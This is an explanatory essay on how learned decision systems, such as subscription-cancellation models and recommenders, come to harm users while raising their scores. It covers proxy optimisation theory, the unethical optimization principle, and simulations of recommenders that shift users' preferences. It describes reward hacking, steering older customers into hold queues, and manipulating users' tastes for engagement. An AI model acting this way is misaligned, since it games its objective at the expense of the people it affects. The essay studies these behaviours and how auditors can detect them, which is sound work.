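# Detecting when deployed learned decision systems pursue their objectives against users

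## What antisocial objective-pursuit means

A learned decision system is software that treats people according to a rule learned from data or by trial and error, rather than written by hand. Engineers choose the kind of rule and the data. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, and websites use them to rank news, set prices, recommend products and match people on dating services. An affected user is anyone whose treatment the system decides or influences. This includes a job applicant whose CV a screening program ranks last, though she never bought the program and may not know that it exists.

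A learned decision system often serves its owner and the users it affects at the same time, but sometimes it scores higher by harming those users. When it does this systematically, the behavior is antisocial objective-pursuit. The term does not imply that the system has a mind, though the word "antisocial" makes that easy to forget.

### Objectives and proxies

Training adjusts a model, which is a formula with many changeable numbers called parameters, to raise a quantity called the objective. A program changes the parameters a little, checks whether the objective went up, keeps the changes that helped, and repeats this until the objective stops rising. In the simplest case, the data are past examples with known answers, such as which borrowers repaid, and the objective is the share of correct predictions. In reinforcement learning, the system has no list of answers, so it acts, receives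 a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought high rewards. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), a review of how to study algorithms by observation and experiment, gives the example of a trading program that learns peculiar short-term strategies from an objective of long-term profit.

This search gives no weight to anything the objective leaves out. Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of a lending model in Carnegie Council's *Designing an Ethical Algorithm, with Michael Kearns* (2019). If the only instruction is to maximise accuracy, and a discriminatory model is one per cent more accurate, the learning algorithm will arrive at that model "because you didn't tell it otherwise".

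A computer can seldom measure what a system's owner wants. A video service wants satisfied viewers but can record only how long they watch, so watch time becomes the objective. A measurable stand-in like this is called a proxy. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) blames the assumption that people's behaviour shows their preferences, which fails whenever a psychological bias drives the choice. The paper also says the profit motive is not the only cause, since non-profit organisations and governments fall short too.

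A hypothetical company sells a subscription. When a customer asks to cancel, a model chooses the next page: a button that ends the subscription, a discount offer, or a telephone number to call during office hours. The model has the customer's age, plan, device and past dealings with the help desk. Its objective is to avoid cancellations, and it gets one point for each request if the account is still open 30 days later. The company would like customers to stay because they enjoy the service, but the model gets the same point whether a customer gladly takes the discount or waits on hold for twenty minutes, gives up and pays for another month. If the telephone page works best on customers over seventy, then after enough requests the model will show it mostly to them, without anyone at the company having to decide that.

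If the company wanted contented customers, this is also reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the stated objective while defeating its purpose. It is not reward hacking if the company wanted to collect a month's fee from anyone it could delay, but the customers on hold are no better off.

### Three conditions

An auditor is anyone who examines a system in a planned way against a stated criterion. To establish antisocial objective-pursuit, an auditor has to show that the system harms affected users, that it does so systematically, and that the harmful conduct raises the score. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is the closest scholarly parallel, covering much the same elements for the narrower case of manipulation.

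Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. For the cancellation page, the natural baseline is the plain button. A retired customer who would have left on Monday but instead makes a phone call and pays for another month is worse off. The customer who keeps watching at half price probably isn't. The choice of baseline can determine the result, so an auditor should fix it before looking at the data. A person's own earlier state is a poor baseline because people change anyway, often for the better. It is also disputed whether influence that bypasses someone's judgement harms them even when the outcome is good, whereas lost money and time are much easier to defend as measures of harm.

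Conduct is systematic when it recurs in a pattern and does not come from chance. An objective that rewards delay does not prove that a system systematically causes delay. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system may never act on an incentive, because it had too little data or training, or because the search stopped at a rule that no small change would improve. Reading the company's objective can therefore give a reason for suspicion, but it does not show what customers see.

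An incentive exists, in their sense, when a behaviour increases the score during training. A more exact version uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from the system's decisions, through facts about the world, to the score. There is an incentive for a behaviour if a path from decision to score passes through it. Here the path runs from the telephone page to a customer who gives up, then to an account still open on day 30, then to one point. A page in pale grey type that gives people headaches harms them every time, but there is no incentive to cause the headaches because no path to the score runs through them.

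Carroll and colleagues also consider covertness and intent. The three conditions leave out covertness because the telephone page costs people money even though it is in plain view. The case for leaving out intent is less clear. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour serves an objective, and they make no claim about its moral status. They concede that nobody agrees on how to establish intent, and some of the criteria they review are hard to check without access to the system's internal model of the world. An auditor with black-box access, who can only send inputs and see outputs, cannot check those criteria. The conditions therefore require a pattern of behaviour instead. This also includes models that arrived at the telephone page by blind adjustment, but how a model got there makes little difference to the customer.

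### Four cases that look alike

Suppose the company's server loses one cancellation request in five hundred at random. Customers pay for months they didn't want, and the score rises slightly because their accounts stay open, but the learned rule caused none of the losses. A fault that affects only old phones is harder to judge, because it produces a pattern that outsiders can easily mistake for targeting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on much more powerful systems, instead separates mistakes from misalignment by what the system knew. It defines a mistake as harm the system did not know would follow, and misalignment as harm it causes knowingly, against the developer's intent. By its own description, the paper uses a very expansive notion of knowing, which includes an "instinctive" bias. An auditor of cancellation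 pages can check whether the page earns points without determining what the system knew.

Bias inherited from data is harder to distinguish from antisocial objective-pursuit, and the Carnegie Council interview contains an example of each. In the first, a racist police force has arrested minorities more often than other people, and a model that uses arrests as a proxy for crime sends more officers to the same streets. The harm is systematic, but the model scores well by matching a record that is wrong, and an accurate count of crimes would remove the reason for the extra patrols. In the second example, which concerns lending, the records may be correct. If rejecting a group, including its good borrowers, raises accuracy by one per cent, then the conduct that harms those borrowers also raises the score, and all three conditions hold. So it helps to ask whether accurate data would fix the problem.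 The policing case may soon become antisocial objective-pursuit, though, because extra patrols lead to extra arrests, the arrests confirm the forecast, and from then on the harmful conduct does raise measured accuracy.

Carroll and colleagues study manipulation that no designer intended and set aside cases where the owner wanted the exploitation. An auditor usually can't exclude those cases, because the page and the customer's bill look the same either way. Evidence of what managers knew lies in e-mails and meeting notes, and it bears on blame more than on whether the conduct occurred. The definition therefore covers intended exploitation, provided that the system learned the conduct. It excludes a rule written by a manager, such as one that sends everyone over seventy to the telephone page, because that is a company policy the system did not learn.

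Misuse by a user is the easiest of the four to separate. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and corporate disclosures, codes an incident as misuse when someone used a system in a way that didn't fit its evident purpose, even if the system worked as designed. A thief's taking over an account and accepting the discount in the owner's name would count as misuse. The model gains a point and the account holder loses money, but the harmful conduct is the thief's. The study gives all harm from use within the intended purpose a single code, whether it came from error, bias or design. A lost request, a biased arrest record and the telephone page would all get that code, so a tally based on this coding alone cannot show how common antisocial objective-pursuit is.

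### The proposal of Kearns and Roth

In 2020 Kearns and Aaron Roth applied the word "antisocial" to algorithms in *Ethical algorithm design should guide technology regulation*, a report for the Brookings Institution. The report describes a program for targeting medical care that led to worse outcomes for black patients, a hiring tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women", and supposedly anonymous MRI scans that outsiders could match to faces. Kearns and Roth blamed these harms on the standard method of machine learning rather than on malice or obvious negligence by the programmers. In this method, a designer specifies an objective, usually a proxy for accuracy or profit, and an algorithm searches for the model that maximises it. The resulting models are very accurate by the chosen measure but often have side effects that nobody foresaw.

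Kearns and Roth argued that audits can find many of these behaviours without access to the code. To check whether a program that predicts reoffending wrongly flags black inmates more often than white ones, an auditor needs only enough queries to compute a few averages. They were troubled that academics and journalists did this work through one-off tests, frequently in breach of the companies' terms of service, while regulators arrived late. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, fined Facebook $5 billion for privacy violations that newspapers had uncovered. Kearns and Roth wanted regulators to have a right to black-box access and to run automated, confidential experiments continually.

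They expected companies to object that access would expose trade secrets. They replied that only regulators would get access, and that US financial regulators already see trading data detailed enough to reveal a hedge fund's strategy. They conceded that the agencies lacked staff with the right training, and saw no alternative to hiring some.

The objection about causes is more awkward for Kearns and Roth. A study had found that Google showed advertisements for science and engineering jobs to men more often than to women, partly because advertisers pay more for women's clicks. Kearns and Roth agreed that Google's algorithm could not be mainly to blame, but replied that measuring the bias is still the first step towards understanding it. That seems right, but it also shows that they use "antisocial" much more broadly than the three conditions allow. The audits they describe would establish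 harm and a pattern, but would not have to establish that the harm raised a score. The MRI case did not involve a score that harm could raise.

### Whether the word attributes a mind

"Antisocial" and "psychopathic" are words for people, but some writers have applied psychiatric ideas extensively to AI. *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (2018) treats many AI safety failures as psychological disorders. *Antisocial Analagous Behavior, Alignment and Human Impact of Google AI Systems* (2024) assesses Google's systems against the criteria for antisocial personality disorder, then cautions against attributing consciousness or intention to them. That caution is correct, but it largely undermines the assessment, because without intention the diagnosis is just a list of bad outputs.

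The best-argued complaint about such language is *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They criticize research on "scheming", the claim that AI systems covertly pursue goals of their own, by comparing it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers grew attached to their animals, collected anecdotes (the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird") and never worked out what a more mundane explanation would predict. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every session with a chimpanzee named Nim and found that the trainers had been unknowingly cueing the signs. Summerfield and colleagues call for control conditions, clearer theories and no unwarranted mentalistic language.

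A single hostile screenshot is not enough to infer a system's motive. Terrace suggested that the chimpanzee Nim had learned that a flurry of signs brought food or tickling sooner, and Summerfield and colleagues liken this to reward hacking. An auditor has to establish the same kind of explanation, one that explains the behavior by reward without assuming a mind.

Criminologists have recently reached a similar position. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, distinguishes deviant conduct, which departs from technical, social or ethical expectations, from unlawful conduct, which breaks a codified rule, and criminal conduct, which falls under criminal law. Two programs that collude to distort prices without breaking the law are deviant. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, reject the word "crime" for AI systems because it implies intent and culpability. They define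 deviance as departure from a rule that a specified audience holds, which "can be studied without attributing a mind". They also rate the evidence that a system did something separately from the evidence for why it did so. In their table of incidents, confidence in who acted is mostly high, but confidence in the reason is medium or low for everything except pricing collusion, which researchers had studied in economic experiments.

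The reply doesn't fit a cancellation page perfectly. Both papers concern autonomous AI agents, which Campedelli sharply distinguishes from older statistical models. Deviance also depends on the audience. The company wanted accounts kept open, so its model breaks none of the company's rules by keeping them open. The model is deviant only under someone else's rule, such as a regulator's rule that leaving should be as easy as joining, so an auditor has to state the rule and who holds it. The company is still responsible for what its model does. Rahwan and colleagues compare studying machine behaviour to studying dogs, where it is useful to know when dogs bite but the owner is still responsible for the bite.

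Auditors have three main methods for finding such conduct after release. In behavioural testing, they set up situations for the system, for instance by opening accounts and asking to cancel them, and record what it does. In counterfactual probing, they change one fact about a customer, such as age, hold everything else fixed, and measure how the system's treatment of the customer changes. In outcome monitoring, they track what happens to real customers over time, including how many of those who asked to leave are still paying a month later.

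## Why optimising a narrow score favours harmful strategies

The cancellation model's score did not count customers' time, so any page that kept accounts open by taking up more of that time raised the score. Much of the theory on this subject elaborates the observation that when a score leaves out something people value, and sacrificing it raises the score, a search for higher scores finds strategies that do so.

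### What the score leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned the observation into a general model. A person cares about several features of the world, called attributes, and prefers more of each. She gives a machine a proxy objective that depends on only some of them. Because resources are limited, increasing any attribute raises a cost function, and the machine can reach only states whose cost is within a budget. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

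In their example, the designer of a website that recommends content cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and she includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the website optimises the proxy, total value rises for a while, flattens and then falls. The same happens whichever two of the four attributes she includes.

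If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Suppose the website settled while some diversity remained. Reducing diversity slightly would make room for more advertising and raise the proxy, so the website had not finished optimising. This argument holds even if the website has no representation of diversity. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write software, likewise argues that exploiting an omission requires neither deception nor an intent to evade checks.

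Leaving a good out of the score can lower welfare, as a simple example shows. A company divides ten units of effort between a measured good $m$, such as retained accounts, and an unmeasured good $u$, such as its customers' time. Welfare is $\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{u}$, so each extra unit of either good adds less than the last. An even split gives $\sqrt{5}+\sqrt{5}\approx4.47$. Maximising $m$ alone puts all ten units into $m$ and gives $\sqrt{10}+0\approx3.16$, which is 29 per cent less.

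Suppose the company starts with one unit in $m$ and nine in $u$, where welfare is 4. Moving units to $m$ raises welfare until the split is even, then lowers it. Welfare is back at 4 when $m$ reaches nine, and the decline gets steeper from there. Moving the last tenth of a unit adds 0.016 through $m$ and takes away 0.316 through $u$. A manager who watched only the first half of the shift would have good reason to trust the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports a similar pattern in experiments, where optimising against a learned stand-in for a better score first raised the better score and then lowered it. The paper compares this result to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's setting.

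Pushing an attribute to its floor does little harm if the floor is high. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for conditions that guarantee harm, and their main one is compactness. Loosely, it means that changing the world far enough in any direction either exceeds the available resources or makes the world bad. When compactness holds, optimising an incomplete proxy brings value below any chosen level, provided that the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough. Compactness holds, for example, when people care less and less about each further unit of an attribute relative to the resources it uses, given some technical conditions on how the attributes add up.

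The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that compactness is both too strong and too weak. It is too strong because it excludes every measure of value that has a worst possible level, although proxies can clearly fail when there is a limit to how bad things get. In the square-root example, welfare can't go below zero, so the theorem doesn't apply, but maximising $m$ is still a bad idea. Compactness is too weak because it guarantees a loss only if floors are low, and they may not be.

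Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state that puts it at its floor is worse than today's. Optimising the proxy must then end in a worse state than the starting point. In the square-root example, the best state without any $u$ has welfare 3.16. Every split that uses all ten units and includes some of both goods has higher welfare, because $(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{u})^2=10+2\sqrt{mu}$. Whether the proxy does harm again depends on the baseline, since the condition fails for a company that wastes most of its resources. If the company starts with one unit of each good, welfare is 2, and putting all ten units into $m$ raises it to 3.16.

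Abandoning $u$ altogether is the extreme case. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) assume instead that a trained system behaves as if it gave some weight to the true goal and some to the score. They apply the economists Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 proof that employees shift effort away from the parts of a job that are hard to measure. If the two weights are equal, the company in the example acts as if it were maximising $\sqrt{m}+\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{u}$. It puts eight units into $m$ and two into $u$, and welfare is 4.24. Wang and Huang call this kind of distortion inevitable, which follows from their assumptions, but the loss here is only 5 per cent.

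In this model, the system gets the extra $m$ by giving up $u$, so the harm raises the score, as the definition of antisocial objective-pursuit requires. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had to assume this separately. Their basic model also allows a machine that destroys a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, which would look more like a broken machine. They rule this out by assuming efficiency, meaning that the machine lowers an omitted attribute only as far as doing so benefits the proxy.

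Besides leaving something out, a score can reward a means instead of the end. The cancellation model gets its point for an account that is open on day 30, which is a means to keeping customers long term. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which even a small reward for an intermediate step makes it optimal to stay at that step forever. The final goal carries a much larger reward, but moving on to it commits the system to spending a very long time elsewhere, which lowers its average reward.

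Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the machine could hold every omitted attribute constant, or that people could keep replacing the proxy as their priorities change. Neth replies that both remedies need measurements that people lack, which is why they used a proxy in the first place. He suggests instead that people stop optimising when things seem to be getting worse overall, which requires them to know only the direction of change.

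### The unethical optimization principle

The omitted-goods model shows where optimisation leads but not how likely it is to lead there. *An unethical optimization principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2020) models a company that picks the best-scoring of a great many strategies, a few of which are unethical. The principle is that the company is disproportionately likely to pick an unethical strategy unless its objective allows sufficiently for that risk.

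In the cancellation case, a strategy is one complete rule for deciding which customer sees which page. Each strategy has an apparent return $A$, which is what the company's software expects it to earn. Some strategies would bring fines, compensation claims or boycotts if people found out about them. $C$ is the cost of those penalties, adjusted for risk, and the software knows nothing about it. Beale and colleagues call a strategy red, or unethical, if $C$ is above zero, and green otherwise. The true return is

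$$T = A - C + Q,$$

where $Q$ collects all other forecasting errors.

The share of red strategies among the candidates is $\eta$ (eta). The probability that the best-scoring strategy is red is $p_U$. The unethical odds ratio compares the two:

$$\Upsilon = \frac{p_U}{1-p_U} \div \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that optimising is no riskier than picking a strategy at random. If the ratio is 10 and one in twenty candidate strategies is red, the optimiser picks a red one about 35 per cent of the time.

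Red strategies look better because the score omits their penalty. Rearranging the equation gives $A = T - Q + C$. If $T - Q$ has the same distribution for red and green strategies, red ones appear to earn more on average, by exactly the average penalty. Penalties also vary in size, so red returns are usually more spread out. Beale and colleagues write $\Delta$ for the higher mean and $1+\gamma$ for the factor by which the spread is larger. How strongly optimisation favours red strategies then depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly very high returns become rare.

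Suppose returns follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and the mean for red strategies is half a standard deviation higher than for green ones. A red strategy is then 2.4 times as likely as a green one to have a return two standard deviations above the green mean, 6.5 times as likely at four, and about 18 times as likely at six. Searching through more strategies raises the winning return, and red strategies are more over-represented at higher returns. As the search grows, the odds ratio therefore increases without limit and $p_U$ approaches 1, even if the share of red strategies is small. A larger spread in red returns has the same effect, even if the means are equal.

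Under a Pareto distribution, very high returns are much more common. The chance of a return above $x$ falls only as $x^{-\nu}$, where a smaller $\nu$ (nu) means a fatter tail. Stretching the returns by $1+\gamma$ multiplies the chance of exceeding any high level by $(1+\gamma)^\nu$, whatever the level. Searching further therefore stops making things worse, and the higher mean no longer matters because it is negligible beside the enormous returns at the top. In the limit,

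$$\Upsilon \to (1+\gamma)^\nu \quad\text{and}\quad p_U \to \frac{\eta(1+\gamma)^\nu}{1-\eta+\eta(1+\gamma)^\nu}.$$

If $\eta = 0.05$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\nu = 7$, the odds ratio is $1.5^7$, or about 17. The odds of drawing a red strategy at random are 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, and multiplying by 17 gives 0.90. So $p_U$ is 0.90/1.90, or about 0.47, which means red strategies are chosen nearly half the time although they make up only a twentieth of the candidates. If red returns are only 5 per cent more spread out ($\gamma = 0.05$), the odds ratio is 1.4 and $p_U$ is 0.07. $p_U$ is very sensitive to $\gamma$, and Beale and colleagues have no measurement of $\gamma$ from a real company.

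They also calculated $p_U$ for searches through 10,000 strategies, a tenth of them red. They used Gaussian returns and two Student $t$ distributions, one with 4 degrees of freedom and one with 12. Student $t$ distributions are bell-shaped but have Pareto-like tails, which are fatter with 4 degrees of freedom than with 12.

| Advantage of red strategies | Gaussian | Student *t*, 12 degrees | Student *t*, 4 degrees |
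|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 9.8% | 9.7% |
| Higher mean (Δ = 0.5) | 41.4% | 20.4% | 11.8% |
| Larger spread (γ = 0.2) | 54.0% | 33.7% | 17.9% |
| Both | 86.8% | 50.1% | 20.7% |

Beale and colleagues advise regulators and owners to be extremely cautious about letting AI systems run unsupervised unless returns are fat-tailed. Some businesses may well have such returns. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper on errors in reward scores, mentions that financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed, so a trading program may be closer to the last column than to the first.

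### How well the premises hold

Nobody seems to have tested the principle on a company's real strategies since 2020, and Beale and colleagues describe their set-up as deliberately oversimplified. Most of the relevant later work concerns Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The premise that matters most is that red strategies look more profitable. Without that advantage, they win about as often as their share of all strategies, as the top row of the table shows. A company can remove the advantage by subtracting the expected penalty from the score, if it can estimate the penalty. Red strategies may also look worse than green ones, for instance if angry customers leave at once. If red returns were 20 per cent less spread out than green returns, with $\nu$ still at 7, the odds ratio would be $0.8^7$, or 0.21, and optimising would favour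 green strategies.

The hidden penalty is also an odd explanation for the advantage, because it implies that conduct nobody will ever punish has no advantage. Yet a telephone page keeps accounts open even if no regulator hears about it. In an appendix, Beale and colleagues give a different reason: one could presumably tweak any ethical strategy slightly to make it more profitable but unethical. This is the trade between $m$ and $u$ again, and it supports the principle better than the penalty does.

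The formulas also assume that red and green returns have tails of the same shape. If one colour's returns have a fatter tail, a strategy of that colour wins with near certainty in a large enough search. This helps explain an apparent contradiction: Beale and colleagues treat fat tails as the safer case, while El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat them as the dangerous one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy. A Gaussian discrepancy does little damage. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a fatter tail than the goal's, the options with the highest measured values tend to be worse for the goal. By their rough rule for fat-tailed discrepancies, a measure with a correlation of 0.9 to the goal is safe only for selecting the top 49 per cent of options, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely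 requires a correlation of 0.99995.

The two papers describe the tails of different quantities. In Beale and colleagues' Pareto case, all returns have fat tails, so a green strategy often wins with a huge return of its own. The danger El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe comes from a fat tail in the error, and a fat-tailed hidden penalty is an error of that kind. It inflates only the red returns, which gives them the fatter tail and makes a red winner nearly certain, so the papers agree on this point.

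El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, this assumption seems not to hold in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. When the goal and discrepancy are both Gaussian and the goal varies more, pushing the measure up keeps improving the goal, even though the correlation between the measure and the goal approaches zero among the top options. In another example, where the discrepancy is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is small, pushing the measure up drives the goal down to zero.

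The Gaussian result exposes a gap in the principle, because $p_U$ doesn't measure how bad the winning strategy is. A strategy counts as red whether it risks a trivial fine or ruin. A search that almost always ends on a red strategy may therefore still do more good than harm. Beale and colleagues suggest allowing for shades of red but don't develop the idea.

Treating strategies as independent draws is unrealistic too, because two cancellation rules that differ in how they treat one customer will earn almost the same. Beale and colleagues propose counting only the strategies whose extreme returns are effectively independent. In their example, they joined 1,001 independent Gaussian values with straight lines and read the result at intervals of a tenth of a step. High values became independent at a distance of one or two steps, so roughly 10,000 readings contained only 500 to 1,000 independent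 ones. A smaller effective number lowers $p_U$ when returns are Gaussian, but it matters less when they are Pareto, because the ratio has a limit. If the red strategies are all near-copies, they may amount to a single draw, and the formulas no longer apply.

Learned systems don't draw strategies at random, and training by small steps may never reach a profitable red strategy far from where it began. Companies also copy each other. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) simulated competitors who adopt whichever practices do well on a proxy. Competition pushed them towards practices that served only the proxy, but their own wish to serve the real goal could limit this drift. Random draws leave out both the competitive pressure and the restraint.

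The comparison with random choice also makes the principle look stronger. Dunning, in *New mathematical principle used to prevent AI from making unethical decisions*, quotes Heather Battey, one of the paper's authors, as saying that the risk is amplified relative to a system that picks a strategy arbitrarily. But companies don't set their cancellation policies at random. A manager seeking profit without a computer has the same incentive to choose harmful strategies, but far fewer strategies to compare. The odds ratio therefore measures the effect of optimising at all, and the effect of replacing the manager with software could be much smaller.

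Finally, "unethical" here means liable to a penalty, which is a poor match for harm to affected users. The telephone page counts as green if the customers on hold never complain and no regulator investigates, while a harmless practice that provokes a boycott counts as red. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) argue that anyone who sets up an optimisation must make value judgements about its decisions, objectives and constraints. Letting future penalties define what is wrong is one such judgement, and it gives the least protection to people least able to get companies penalised. An auditor can redefine red as harmful and keep the formulas, which need only two groups of strategies with different returns. But the penalty then no longer explains why red strategies look profitable, so the auditor has to show that they do.

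### Inspecting the highest scorers first

If optimisation favours red strategies, they should be most common among the top scorers, so an inspector with limited time should begin there. Beale and colleagues propose taking a large sample of strategies, ranking them by apparent return and having people examine the top $k$. This finds the strategies that the company is most likely to use. In their example of motor insurers' pricing rules, the inspector would look for rules that use a customer's name in a discriminatory way.

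The share of red strategies among the top $k$, written $\hat p$, also gives an estimate of their share among all candidates:

$$\hat\eta = \frac{\hat p}{(1-\hat p)\,\Upsilon + \hat p}.$$

Suppose an inspector reads the 200 best-scoring versions of the cancellation rule and judges 94 of them (47 per cent) unethical. If the odds ratio is 17, the estimated unethical share of all candidates is 0.47/(0.53 × 17 + 0.47), or about 5 per cent.

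The odds ratio used in this formula must match the group of strategies that the ranking selects, or the estimate can be badly wrong. In the simulation with Gaussian returns and both advantages, $p_U$ was 86.8 per cent, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 59. That ratio describes the single best strategy. Red strategies were less over-represented in the top 200, where they made up only 38.6 per cent. Combining this share with the ratio of 59 gives an estimate of about 1 per cent, when the true share was 10 per cent. With the fattest tails, the over-representation is much the same at every high level of return, and the formula gives 11 per cent.

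Fat tails also make the ratio harder to work out. An inspector needs to know how red and green returns differ, which means classifying some additional strategies outside the top group. In the simulations with both advantages, a statistical test on the top 200 detected a difference between red and green returns in about 90 per cent of Gaussian samples. With the fattest tails, it did so in about 5 per cent, which is the test's false-alarm rate. Beale and colleagues warn against relying much on the precision of such estimates.

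The rule works much better as a way of finding bad strategies. A random 200 would contain about 20 red strategies. The top 200 contained about 77 with Gaussian returns and 46 with the fattest tails, so the inspector finds at least twice as many for the same work. This assumes that a person can recognise a harmful strategy by examining it, which is plausible for a short pricing rule but much less so for a model with millions of parameters. An inspector may be able to discover how such a model treats people over seventy only by running it on their records.

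The inspector also needs the list of candidate strategies and their apparent returns. The company has both, and a regulator could demand them, but an outsider with black-box access sees only the strategy that was selected.

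## How systems trained on people's reactions learn to influence them

Ranking strategies by their returns ignores that customers change in response to what a company does to them. Suppose the subscription company retrains its cancellation model every month on the latest requests. The model chooses a page, the customer reacts, and her reaction is added to the training data. A customer who waited on hold for twenty minutes in March may hang up after two minutes in June because she remembers the earlier wait. The model then gets its point in June partly because of what it did to her in March.

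So the score can rise because the model gets better at matching pages to customers, or because the customers become easier to keep. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, named the second effect auto-induced distributional shift, which means a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. They stress that such a change can be good. For example, a collision alarm that works well leaves less data on collisions because it prevents them, which is what drivers want.

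### A test for the incentive to change people

A causal influence diagram shows an incentive to discourage customers the same way it shows an incentive to delay them, as a path from the decision to the score. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that a diagram with one decision $D$ and a score $U$ allows an incentive to control a variable $X$ if, and only if, it contains a path $D \to \cdots \to X \to \cdots \to U$.

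They call this an instrumental control incentive, because controlling $X$ is a tool for raising the score. It exists in a given situation if, under every best policy, some alternative decision $d$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U].$$

Here $U_{X_d}$ is the score when the system acts as it normally would, but $X$ takes the value that $d$ would have given it.

In the cancellation case, let $X$ be the customer's confidence that she can get out of the subscription. Suppose that 60 per cent of accounts like hers stay open when the trained model shows the telephone page, but that only 45 per cent would stay open if customers saw that page and kept the confidence a plain button would have given them. The 15-point difference affects the score through $X$, so the model has an incentive to discourage her. It has no such incentive over the wish to leave that she arrived with, even though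 the company would like to control it, because no arrow in the causal diagram leads from the page to that wish.

Everitt and colleagues' own example is a recommender that chooses posts to get clicks. Posts influence opinions, and opinions influence clicks, so the diagram allows an incentive to shift opinions. They propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions doesn't increase the reward. The subscription company could do much the same by showing some customers each offer beside a working cancel button, training a second model to predict who accepts, and scoring pages by predicted acceptance. This works only if those customers haven't already learned to expect a queue. Everitt and colleagues likewise warn that the click predictions must not include the effect of earlier posts.

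The test uses only the layout of the arrows, so it requires knowing that layout and can't measure how strong an incentive is. A path shows only that an incentive is possible, and almost any system that earns its score from people's reactions will have such a path.

### Two simulated recommenders

Whether a system acts on such an incentive depends partly on how it learns. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if the behaviour would raise performance, "revealed" if the learner would find the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the learner adopts it. A recommender that learns only from the next click is not rewarded for changing how a reader behaves later, so the incentive to do so may be present but hidden.

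Krueger and colleagues built simple tests to see what brings out a hidden incentive. In one, a program guesses two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one number, the other becomes easier to predict in the next round. Ordinary training, which corrects only the current error, kept the guesses near zero. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often gave up accuracy in the current round to make the next one easier, although nobody had changed the measure of performance.

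Krueger and colleagues' second simulation was a toy news site with several types of reader and article. The recommender put one type of article at the top of the page. This increased the reader's interest in that type, and made readers of the same type as her more or less likely to come back, depending on how much they liked it. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommenders more accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. The mix of readers changed faster too, and typically shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps. The researchers tried moving each learner between copies of the environment so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but failed on the news site.

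Krueger and colleagues wrote the drift into their simulation, so its appearance there is not evidence of drift on real news sites. They showed that a change in the training method can increase the drift while the objective stays the same. This matters for an auditor because companies commonly test several versions of a model and keep the one with the best monthly figures. Even if each version learns only from the next click, choosing by monthly figures favors versions that have changed their users in ways that raise those figures.

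Other recommenders are designed to plan ahead. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a short-sighted recommender with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a series of recommendations. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes that they expected the recommender to serve well. Users whose tastes fell in either of two regions also chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage.

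Carroll and colleagues valued the items users chose in three ways: by the users' current tastes, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations, which are a rough substitute for having no recommender. A third recommender's objective included all three values.

| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Long-horizon, all three values |
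|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender achieved much higher engagement than the others by recommending items that its users would have found worthless at the start. The results in the last column are less impressive than they look, because any system should do better on measures that its designers added to the objective. Still, adding those measures reduced engagement only modestly.

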